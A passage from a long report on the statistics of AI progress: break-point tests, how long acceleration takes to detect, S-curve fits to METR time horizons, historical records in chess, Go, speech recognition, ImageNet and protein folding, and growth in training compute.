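| One fixed date | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 40% of the record | 5.93 | 7.47 | 10.84 |
| Middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

If the date of the change is fixed in advance, the simulated 5% threshold is 3.79, which corresponds to the ordinary 3.84. If the date is found by searching the middle 70% of the record, the threshold is 8.68, more than twice as high. Andrews derived these values for large samples and for data without a trend, so they aren't exact for a trend whose slope changes, but they show how large the correction can be.

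A pseudo-score test avoids the search over candidate dates by averaging the term max(0, t − τ) across them, which leaves one ordinary coefficient to test. On the eight scores, this gives an F of 6.3, just below the ordinary critical value of 6.6. *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) recommends pseudo-score statistics for detecting a change and for planning how many observations a study needs.

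A sixty-year record may contain several breaks, and a model that allows only one can place it between two real ones. Bai and Perron developed the theory for this case in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). Their method finds the set of dates that minimises the total RSS. To choose the number of breaks, it starts with few and tests whether adding one improves the fit by more than chance would, then repeats. The method needs a lot of data. A standard example in the manual for the statistics program EViews tests for up to five breaks in 103 quarterly interest rates and requires at least 15 observations in each stretch, a minimum that 17 record-setting AI models would barely meet for one stretch.

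### How long a new slope must run

If progress speeds up tomorrow, how long we must wait to be confident of it depends on the standard error of the new slope, which is σ/√Σ(t − t̄)². Here σ is the typical scatter of scores around the line, t is the date of each score, and t̄ is the average date.

If m scores a year arrive at even intervals for T years, there are mT of them, and their average squared distance from the middle date is about T²/12. The sum is therefore mT³/12, and

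standard error of the slope = √(12σ²/(mT³))

Let Δ be the difference between the new slope and the old, and assume that we know the old one precisely. Δ reaches two standard errors when

T = (48σ²/(mΔ²))^(1/3)

If an index gains 8 points a year and then 15, with four records a year that scatter by 3 points around the line (numbers close to those of the ECI), then T = (48 × 9/(4 × 49))^(1/3), or 1.3 years. After 1.3 years, the chance of passing the two-standard-error mark is only about a half. For an 80% chance, T has to be about a quarter longer, or 20 months. If the new stretch has to start where the old line ended, the 48 becomes 12 and the waits shrink by more than a third, but this assumes that we know the date of the bend and that there was no jump.

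Because of the cube root, halving the wait takes eight times as many scores. Noise has a larger effect. Doubling the scatter lengthens the wait by 59%, and so does halving the size of the speed-up.

### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their benchmark-stitching method would detect a speed-up by simulating data with a known one. In a typical setup, 600 models appeared at random dates between 2020 and 2030, and their capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until the speed-up at the start of 2027. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rose at a steady rate throughout. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone and fitted a line with a change of slope to the frontier.

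When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise was four times the baseline level as when it was half the baseline. It was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The formula for T gives similar answers. With 60 models a year, a scatter of 0.05 units (the paper's example value) and a slope that rises by 0.55, the wait is 2.3 months. An eightfold increase in noise should multiply the wait by 8^(2/3), or 4, close to the simulated 4.1. But the formula also predicts that a fourfold acceleration takes about half as long to notice as a doubling, while in the simulation the size of the acceleration made little difference.

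The detection rule may explain this. The method reports an acceleration when the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold, without testing whether noise could produce that ratio. Just after a candidate break, the later slope depends on only a few scores, so two that are high by chance can push the ratio over the threshold even if the true pace hasn't changed. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on noise and the length of observation.

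If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so an alarm would be right 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On real data, the method estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under the threshold of 2.

The two-to-three-month figure also depends on the data having fairly little noise. The simulated noise of 0.05 units is about 1.2 points on the published index, well below the 3 points in the earlier example. It was normally distributed, but three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the real errors rejected a normal distribution.

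### Records and correlated errors

Most charts of the AI frontier keep only models that beat every earlier one. This throws away most of the data (Epoch AI's 17 points came from 149 models) and favours lucky scores. If 100 equally capable models were released one after another, with some noise in each score, the nth model would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far. We should therefore expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 records, or about 5, so the chart would show about five rising points even though the models hadn't improved. Releasing more models each year creates more chances for a lucky score, which can make the line steeper on its own.

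More frequent releases also make progress appear to speed up if the chart carries the best score forward until the next record. Suppose laboratories improve steadily by 12 points a year and release one model a year. The chart will then be, on average, 6 points below the laboratories' true level. With four releases a year, it will be only 1.5 points below. Switching from one release a year to four therefore raises the chart by an average of 4.5 points, even though the laboratories are improving no faster.

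Epoch AI checked for these effects by preparing each of its datasets in four ways. The first kept only records, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day. One carried the best score forward, and the other drew a straight line from each record to the next, which removes the staircase. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

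A set of 365 daily values may come from only four models, so their errors are nearly identical, but the ordinary formulas treat each value as independent evidence. Even separate models can share errors if they come from one family or if developers trained them for the same tests. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is ρ and fades steadily with distance, a long series of n scores carries about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, that is a third of n. The true standard error of the slope is then about 1.7 times the ordinary one, and a few good models in a row can easily look like a change of slope.

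Bai and Perron's theory allows for errors of this kind. But O'Reilly and Whelan's *Testing Parameter Stability* (2005) found that Andrews's thresholds work poorly in time series where the explanatory variables change slowly or the noise varies in size. The noise in AI scores does vary in size. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's index score between 114.6 and 132.7, and Gemini 3 Pro's between 151.5 and 158.4, a range less than half as wide.

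O'Reilly and Whelan's remedy is a "wild bootstrap". It starts with the line fitted without a break, randomly flips the sign of each score's error and adds the errors back at their original dates, so noisy periods stay noisy. The computer searches thousands of these artificial records for a break and uses the largest statistic from each to set a threshold suited to the data.

### An S-curve far below its ceiling

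Simple algebra explains why an early S-curve is so hard to tell from an exponential. In the logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), let x = L·e^(k(t − t₀)), which is a pure exponential. Then

y = x / (1 + x/L)

The gap between the two curves, as a share of the exponential, is (x − y)/x = y/L. So a measure that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential, and its slope on a logarithmic axis, k(1 − y/L), has fallen 5% from its starting value.

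S-curves with very different ceilings can therefore fit the same early data. When the exponential reaches 5, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is at 4.76, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 4.98. To tell them apart, we would need measurements accurate to a few per cent. Estimates of METR's time horizon are much less precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, Epoch AI used a figure of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225.

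Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) showed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* how much the answer depends on the method. METR had fitted an S-curve to its data and put the midpoint, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

Much of the difference probably comes from the scale each group used to measure errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. On that scale, a 10% miss for a model with a 160-minute horizon counts as 256 (16 squared), while the same percentage miss for GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds, hardly counts at all. The newest models therefore largely determine the shape of their curve. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340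 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its exponential to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

They also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. As the first levels off, the second takes over, and the total can keep looking exponential. Once reasoning levels off too, continued growth would need another breakthrough. The model put the midpoint of the base-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026, and its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the two parts multiply, and 15 AI models are too few data points to estimate so many parameters reliably.

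Ge and colleagues say that the data alone can't rule out either shape, and that they offer an alternative to METR's forecast rather than a refutation. Their simpler curve is a logistic, which levels off at twice its midpoint value. Frontier models had horizons of about 100 minutes at the midpoint, in June 2025, so the ceiling should be near 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same week as Ge and colleagues' paper, was 719 minutes. That is strong evidence against a 200-minute ceiling, though a much higher one would still fit.

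### Predicting scores the curve has not seen

Expanding-window cross-validation can test a curve's predictions without waiting for new models. Researchers hide the later part of a record, fit a curve to the earlier part and measure how well it predicts the hidden scores. They then add one more score to the visible part and repeat. A curve with too many parameters may fit the noise in the visible scores, but that doesn't help it predict the hidden ones.

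Using the eight invented scores, we can start with years 0 to 4 and predict one year ahead at a time. At each step, we have to re-estimate the bent line's break date from only the scores up to that point.

| Years used | Next score | Straight line predicts | Bent line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 45 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 0–5 | 49 | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| 0–6 | 58 | 52.9 | 55.7 |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.7 for the straight line and 2.6 for the bent one. All of that advantage comes from the final year, since both models had a typical error of 2.8 after the first two predictions.

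Epoch AI used the method to compare its eight candidate curves. It started with at least four or five scores and, at each step, measured errors on the next score and on all scores within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, so it couldn't pick the horizon that gave the most interesting result. It also calculated the errors on daily values, so that months with many releases wouldn't dominate the average.

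Epoch AI checked how much a ranking depended on a few scores by removing each score in turn, or each block of a tenth of the days, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that ranked above the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. It often left several curves in the leading group, so the comparison supports a faster pace more firmly than it supports any one shape.

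The test hides scores from the computer, but not from the researchers who chose the curves. They included one of the eight curves, which gives reasoning models a separate line, after seeing how well those models performed. Nobody making a forecast in early 2024 would have known to draw that line. The curve's predictions within the test are fair, but its inclusion partly reflects hindsight, and only scores from models released after the comparison can remove that advantage.

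## Performance records on single tasks, from 1960s game programs to image recognition

Among the single tasks that researchers have followed for decades, board games have the oldest records, because every game ends in a clear result.

### Chess

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote, on paper, the first published program that could play a full game of chess. Progress since then has been fairly regular, according to *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by the research project AI Impacts. Early programs were no match for serious players. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) quotes the chess master David Levy, who saw no point in a formal match against any program until 1977, when Chess 4.5 began to do well.

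Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, combined several sets of ratings and found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A player with a 50-point lead can expect to score 57%, so each year's best program was only slightly better than the last. In a 1994 article, L. Stephen Coles had estimated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960.

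The two rates may differ because they describe different machines. The figure of 50 fits the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which rose smoothly by that amount each year from 1985 to 2007. SSDF tests programs on ordinary computers, while the strongest machines of the early 1980s used supercomputers or special chips, so its list started well below the strongest machines and had further to rise. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2,000 points, and the best of 2006 had 2,902, a rise of only 35 points a year.

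IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but six games are too few to establish a rating. On SSDF's figures, the best program first passed the best human in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* therefore estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. AI Impacts gives the top program's rating in July 2020 as 3,558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006 if the two ratings are comparable.

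That condition matters because each rating list has its own zero point. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found the program Stockfish 14 at 3,745 points in 2021 on a list for fast games, but we can't conclude from this that chess programs improved by 187 points in a year. Lists also change their methods. In early 2012, all the top programs on one list lost around 200 points at once, although the programs from 2011 played as well as before.

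The largest jump in the SSDF record came in 2008. AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace, using this formula from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier gain per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts measures a jump in performance by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it is. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly departs from it.

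The 2008 jump in chess ratings was equivalent to four extra years of progress, or gaining about 250 points in one year instead of 50. SSDF had moved to faster computers, which added 120 points to the average program, and at the same time a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had kept their old computers also jumped, so the new program explains part of the rise.

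In 2013, Grace saw almost no progress since that jump, though it later resumed. AI Impacts found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to 10 or more years of progress. A straight line fits the chess record well over the whole period.

Chess programs are now far stronger than any human. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster computers account for 30–50% of their recent gains. When the top programs play each other from the normal starting position, they draw so often that testers give them unbalanced openings to get decisive games.

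### Go

Go players start with kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu, and then earn dan ranks, which count up. A weaker player can put extra stones on the board before the game, roughly one for each amateur rank between the players. These handicaps let researchers test weak programs against strong people, so the record starts long before programs could win an even game.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace estimated in a 2013 study that programs later improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but the progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches against strong young players, the handicap the programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it didn't change for three years.

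computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* estimates strength from public games between people and leading programs. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals each gave the program Handtalk 11 stones. One won and two lost, which put Handtalk at about 6 kyu. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a professional of the highest rank, by four games to one. On the site's scale, Lee's rank is 14 stones above 6 kyu, so the programs had gained about 0.8 stones a year. The site treats a stone as worth the same at every level and mixes several countries' ranking systems, so this figure is rough.

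The average hides a change in the middle. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs. Chess programs could use extra speed to search more moves ahead, but Go offers far more moves per turn, and programmers had no good formula for judging who was ahead. In 2006 they introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many simulated games that begin with it. A rule called UCT decides which move to try next by choosing the one with the highest value of

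w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulated games that used the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the number of simulated games from the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried. Computers can run the simulated games in parallel, so extra processors became useful again. From 2009 the program Zen19 gained nearly one dan a year.

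In late 2014 programmers began to add deep neural networks to Go programs. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Facebook's program improved by two or three dan within a few months. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, before its match with Lee Sedol.

The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength", but Brundage doubted that the improvement was so sudden. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which Brundage judged to be off by one year. AlphaGo arrived roughly on time by that trend, but progress had slowed after 2011, so it may have been a few years early relative to the more recent trend.

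AlphaGo also had more people and machines behind it than any earlier Go program. Most of its rivals had been written by one or two people or a university group, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20. The largest version used 280 graphics processors, and a version with only one was barely stronger than the best rivals. A chart of the best program at each date doesn't show whether a jump came from better methods or a sudden increase in effort. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* notes that AI Impacts considered Go, adjusted for hardware, an especially important case to check, but Go is not among the group's 21 published case studies.

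Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that programs passed beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Five months later, in October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Go programs thus improved over a long period, slowed for a while, sped up after 2006 and improved sharply from late 2014.

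Go programs now play well above the level of the best professionals in ordinary games, but they still have odd weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that another computer program had helped to find. A rating reflects average results against the usual opponents, so it can stay very high while a weakness like this goes unnoticed.

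### Speech recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began running shared tests of speech recognition in the late 1980s. The usual measure is the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. The first tests used sentences with a small vocabulary, read aloud. As error rates fell, NIST moved on to broadcast news, telephone calls and finally meetings.

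Transcription of telephone conversations has one of the longer records. IBM reported error rates of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in a 2004 evaluation, 8.0% in 2015 and 5.5% in 2017. The error rate was halving about every 6 years up to 2004, every 12 years from 2004 to 2015, and every 4 years after that. The test recordings varied, so these rates are approximate, but the slowdown after 2004 matches what researchers said at the time. According to Grace's 2013 study, the speech scientist Roger K. Moore claimed in 2012 that error rates in conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20–50%. IBM was already below 20% on telephone calls, so he presumably had harder recordings in mind.

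By then, deep learning had begun to end the plateau. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network to cut the error rate on one set of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. NIST's historical chart ends in 2009, so it shows the plateau but not the recovery.

Other language tasks had also stalled. Reported accuracy in parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. The tests behind these figures aren't fully comparable. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a common pattern in which a simple method does fairly well, moderate effort improves the results somewhat, and further gains become "extremely difficult and extremely slow".

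That was a fair description of the methods available before about 2011, but it was a poor predictor of the next decade, because the slowdown came from those methods and a new one could restart progress. An S-curve fitted to these records in 2010 would probably have had a ceiling that was far too low.

Other extrapolations were too hopeful. A 2003 paper by Moore extended the relation between training data and speech recognition errors on broadcast news, and projected zero errors at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours and still makes mistakes, though its recordings covered many languages and conditions besides broadcast news.

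By 2017 the best speech recognition systems were close to human accuracy on the standard test of transcribing phone calls. Microsoft estimated the error rate of professional transcribers at 5.9%, and IBM estimated it at 5.1%. The test is now nearly useless for comparing systems, but noisy rooms, strong accents and overlapping speakers still cause errors.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. AlexNet, the deep neural network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in 2012, had an error rate of 16.4%. A version that used outside training images got 15.3%. The table shows the best entries that didn't use outside images.

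| Year | Error rate | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the 2012 jump on three scales, and the rates above give the same results. The calculation on the raw error rate goes like this:

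1. From 2010 to 2011 the error rate fell by 2.4 points, so that is the earlier pace.
2. From 2011 to 2012 it fell by 9.4 points.
3. At the earlier pace, that fall would have taken 9.4/2.4, or 3.9 years.
4. It took one year, so the jump is 2.9 years.

The jump is 0.65/0.13 − 1, or about 4 years, when measured on the logarithm of the error rate, and nearly 6 years when measured on the reciprocal, 1/error. All three figures are below the 10-year threshold, even though the computer-vision researcher Yann LeCun wrote in a 2013 email that "the entire CV community was stunned" by the result.

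The jump is also uncertain because the earlier pace comes from a single interval. If the 2011 winner had scored 27% instead of 25.8%, the earlier pace would have been half as fast, and the jump, measured by raw error rate, would have been nearly 8 years.

The formula does not cover what happened after 2012. From 2012 to 2017, the error rate halved about 0.57 times a year, more than four times the pace between 2010 and 2011. If AlexNet had been a one-off jump, the error rate would have gone back to falling at the earlier pace. Measured in halvings, the record looks like a break in the trend that starts with AlexNet. Measured in percentage points, the falls became smaller after 2012 because there was less error left to remove.

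Two contests before the break are too few to establish a rate of progress, but other tests also suggest that progress had been slow. Grace's 2013 study reports that object detection in photographs improved little in 2011 in an older contest, PASCAL VOC. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows object detection performance staying almost flat for years, then rising from 2012 or 2013. According to the same blog, only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, and almost all did a year later.

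AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* puts a trained human annotator's error rate at 5.1%, and the winning program of 2015 had a lower rate. The organisers ended the annual contest in 2017. Researchers still use the images, but many of the remaining errors come from wrong or ambiguous labels, so the test can't measure much further progress.

### Protein structures

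A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the organisers can test each prediction against an answer that no team has seen.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% within those distances scores 70. Predictions that score above about 90 are comparable in accuracy to laboratory measurements.

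On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best teams scored near 40 for about a decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median of 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87.0 in 2020. Its median across all proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4.

The AI Impacts formula doesn't work well on this record because the earlier pace was close to zero. If scores had been rising by half a point a year, the 19-point gain of 2018 would be a jump of about 36 years. At a tenth of a point a year, it would be 187 years, and with no rise, the formula divides by zero. The proteins also change from one contest to the next, so we can't determine from the data which of these rates is right.

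In 2018 the next two teams scored about 52.5, two-thirds of the way from 40 to AlphaFold's score. Most of that year's gain was therefore shared across the leading teams, several of which had also started to use deep learning. The 2020 gain was much more specific to DeepMind. Scores plateaued, then rose in two large steps, which left too little room below 100 for a third.

DeepMind didn't enter CASP in 2022, but many of the top teams built on AlphaFold 2. Predicting the shape of a single ordinary protein is now largely a solved problem. CASP has moved on to groups of proteins, RNA molecules and how drugs attach to proteins, where predictions are less reliable.

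### How often large jumps occur

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, applied its formula to 38 records in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of them contained at least one jump of 10 years or more, and 15 contained one of 100 years or more. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

Some of these jumps were very large. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the speed of messages across the ocean. Telecommunications bandwidth and the energy of particle accelerators had no substantial jumps.

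These numbers aren't a fair estimate of how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have jumped. It gathered about 90 suggestions, some by offering rewards, and studied the ones with usable data. It therefore treats the 32% of records with a large, robust jump as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with apparently big jumps. Its author guessed that 4 of the 50 (8%) would prove to have large, robust jumps on closer study, and thought that even this might be too high.

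The formula is also designed to find jumps, so it can miss a lasting change of pace. Suppose chess programs had gained 50 points a year and then began to gain 100. The first result at the new pace would count as a jump of one year, and later results would count as even less once the faster pace became part of the trend. To reach the 10-year threshold, a program would have to gain 550 points in one year, enough to score 96% against the previous best. The finding that neither chess nor ImageNet had a substantial jump is therefore consistent with a break in ImageNet's slope.

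Several of AI Impacts' other records contain breaks of this kind. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new group of materials arrived in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. In a 2020 summary of the project, Grace writes that a change in the growth rate is often the more basic event and the jump is just the start of it. The record after AlexNet also has a jump followed by faster growth.

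### Which tasks have records

Deep learning ended slow periods in speech recognition around 2011 and image recognition in 2012, sped up progress in Go from 2014, and ended a plateau in protein structure prediction by 2018. Chess programs kept improving at close to their earlier rate. Together, the four speedups are stronger evidence of faster progress after about 2011 than any one of them alone, because the tasks have little in common except the use of deep learning. But the speedups are spread over seven years, and these tasks are well known partly because deep learning worked so well on them. A random sample of tasks from 2010 would probably show smaller gains.

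Grace's 2013 study shows how the selection of problems can exaggerate progress. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability look for true and false values that make a logical formula true. In regular competitions, they improved by 5–15% a year. But one researcher had collected problems to illustrate how fast the field was moving, and on one of these the solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speed-up of about 180,000 times. His collection also included the problem c6288, which no solver finished within the time limit in any of his tests, so results on that problem alone would show no progress.

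Grace therefore trusts competitions more than histories written afterwards, and problems chosen early more than problems chosen once progress had begun. But even competitions favour skills that are easy to score. Counting the words a speech recogniser gets wrong in a fixed set of recordings is easier than finding out how many everyday situations it works in, so developers are likely to reduce those errors faster than they extend the range of situations.

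Old records can also end because the task stops mattering. Many early language programs needed a parser to translate a sentence or answer a question. Large language models do both without a separate parsing step, so further gains in parsing accuracy would now matter little to most users. A task's record also leaves out what its methods make possible elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it is building the search and reasoning principles behind AlphaGo into a system that proposes scientific hypotheses.

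The biggest gap in single-task records is that they don't show how many tasks are improving at once. Suppose every task takes 20 years to go from the first useful results to human level, always at the same pace. If progress begins on one new task each year, 20 tasks will be improving at any time. If it later begins on two new tasks each year, 40 will eventually be improving at once, and AI will reach human level on twice as many tasks a year. The slope of each task's record would still be the same as before.

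A steady chess record is compatible with a large acceleration in AI as a whole, because the range of tasks on which AI makes progress may have widened. In the 1960s, programs could make measurable progress on only a few tasks, and many of the tasks that a single language model can now do had no useful scores before 2020. To measure any such acceleration, we would need a list of tasks drawn up in advance, including those AI could not do at all, and nobody kept such a list from the 1960s.

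## Training compute since the 1950s, and comparisons that separate hardware from software

No one kept a continuous record of what AI could do over the past sixty years, but researchers have reconstructed much of what went into building it, including training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model to its data, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its values can be compared as ratios, it has no maximum, and it applies equally to a learning machine of the 1950s and a current language model. It excludes purely symbolic programs, which had no training.

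### Estimating compute from old papers

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations or an important place in the field's history. Few papers state their training compute, so the researchers estimated it with two methods from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

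One method counts operations. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process an image, and each multiply-add is two operations. Training also includes a backward pass that adjusts the network's connections, which brings the total to three times the forward pass. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method multiplies chips by time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of that speed:

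2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI reports that the two methods often agree quite well, though the estimate from chips and time can easily be off by a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, and for systems older than 2012 OpenAI aims only for the right power of ten. These errors are small compared with the range of the record, which spans about nineteen powers of ten.

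The estimates cover only the final training run. They leave out failed attempts, experiments to choose settings, and the computation needed to run the model after training.

### The break around 2010

A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. The last column below converts Sevilla and colleagues' results. (Their conclusion gives 18 months for the earliest period, but their fitted value is 21.3.)

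| Period | Models | Doubling time in months (95% range) | Growth per year (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× (1.3–1.6) |
| 2010–2022 | 72, without the very largest | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× (2.5–6.9) |
| Late 2015–2022 | 16 very large ones | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× (1.6–2.9) |

Before 2010, training compute grew at close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers were apparently using whatever a fairly constant budget could buy. OpenAI found the same pace in a smaller set of older systems, and noticed that it changed little during the AI winters. After 2010, compute grew much faster than chips improved, so developers must have used more chips and spent more money on each model.

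Errors in the estimates can't explain this break. Even if the 1952 figure were ten times too high and the 2010 figure ten times too low, the doubling time before 2010 would be about 18 months, still three times as long as the later one.

The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the field rather than by searching for the best-fitting date. They argue that by 2010 training on graphics processors was already common and some networks were as deep as AlexNet. Speech researchers also turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. Moving the boundary to 2012 hardly changes the doubling times, which become 19.6 months before it and 5.7 months after.

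The levels of the fitted lines are weak evidence for the earlier date, 2010. The later line starts at two to five times the level where the earlier one ends if the boundary is 2010, and at 13 to 33 times that level if it is 2012. Two years of growth at the new pace amount to a factor of about 19, so faster growth beginning by 2010 would explain most of the larger gap. The evidence is weak because only seven of the models date from those two years.

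### The very large models of 2015

Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, some companies trained models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other models from the same year. Sevilla and colleagues treat these very large models as a third era. Compute for the remaining models kept doubling about every six months, while compute for the very large ones doubled every ten months.

This is a jump in level followed by slower growth. When compute grows 4.3 times a year, a hundredfold jump equals a little over three years of growth and a thousandfold jump equals less than five, so neither would reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

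The very large models may not be a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then found a rule that selected about the same ones. Under this rule, a model counted as very large if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. If all the models belonged to one group with bell-shaped scatter, 22% of them would pass that test. In the data from 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 did, or 24%. Other thresholds give similar doubling times, but any threshold would split even a single group in two.

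The record for training compute also seems to have jumped without a lasting change in its growth rate. Excluding two versions of AlphaGo, it doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 7.5 months afterwards, but these figures come from only seven and nine record-setting systems, respectively. Sevilla and colleagues say they aren't confident in the distinction between the two groups, and Epoch AI's 2024 update replaced that distinction with a simpler one, the ten largest models at each date.

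### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's 2018 analysis compared 15 well-known systems and found that the compute used to train the largest had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Within weeks, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing so fast would quickly become unaffordable.

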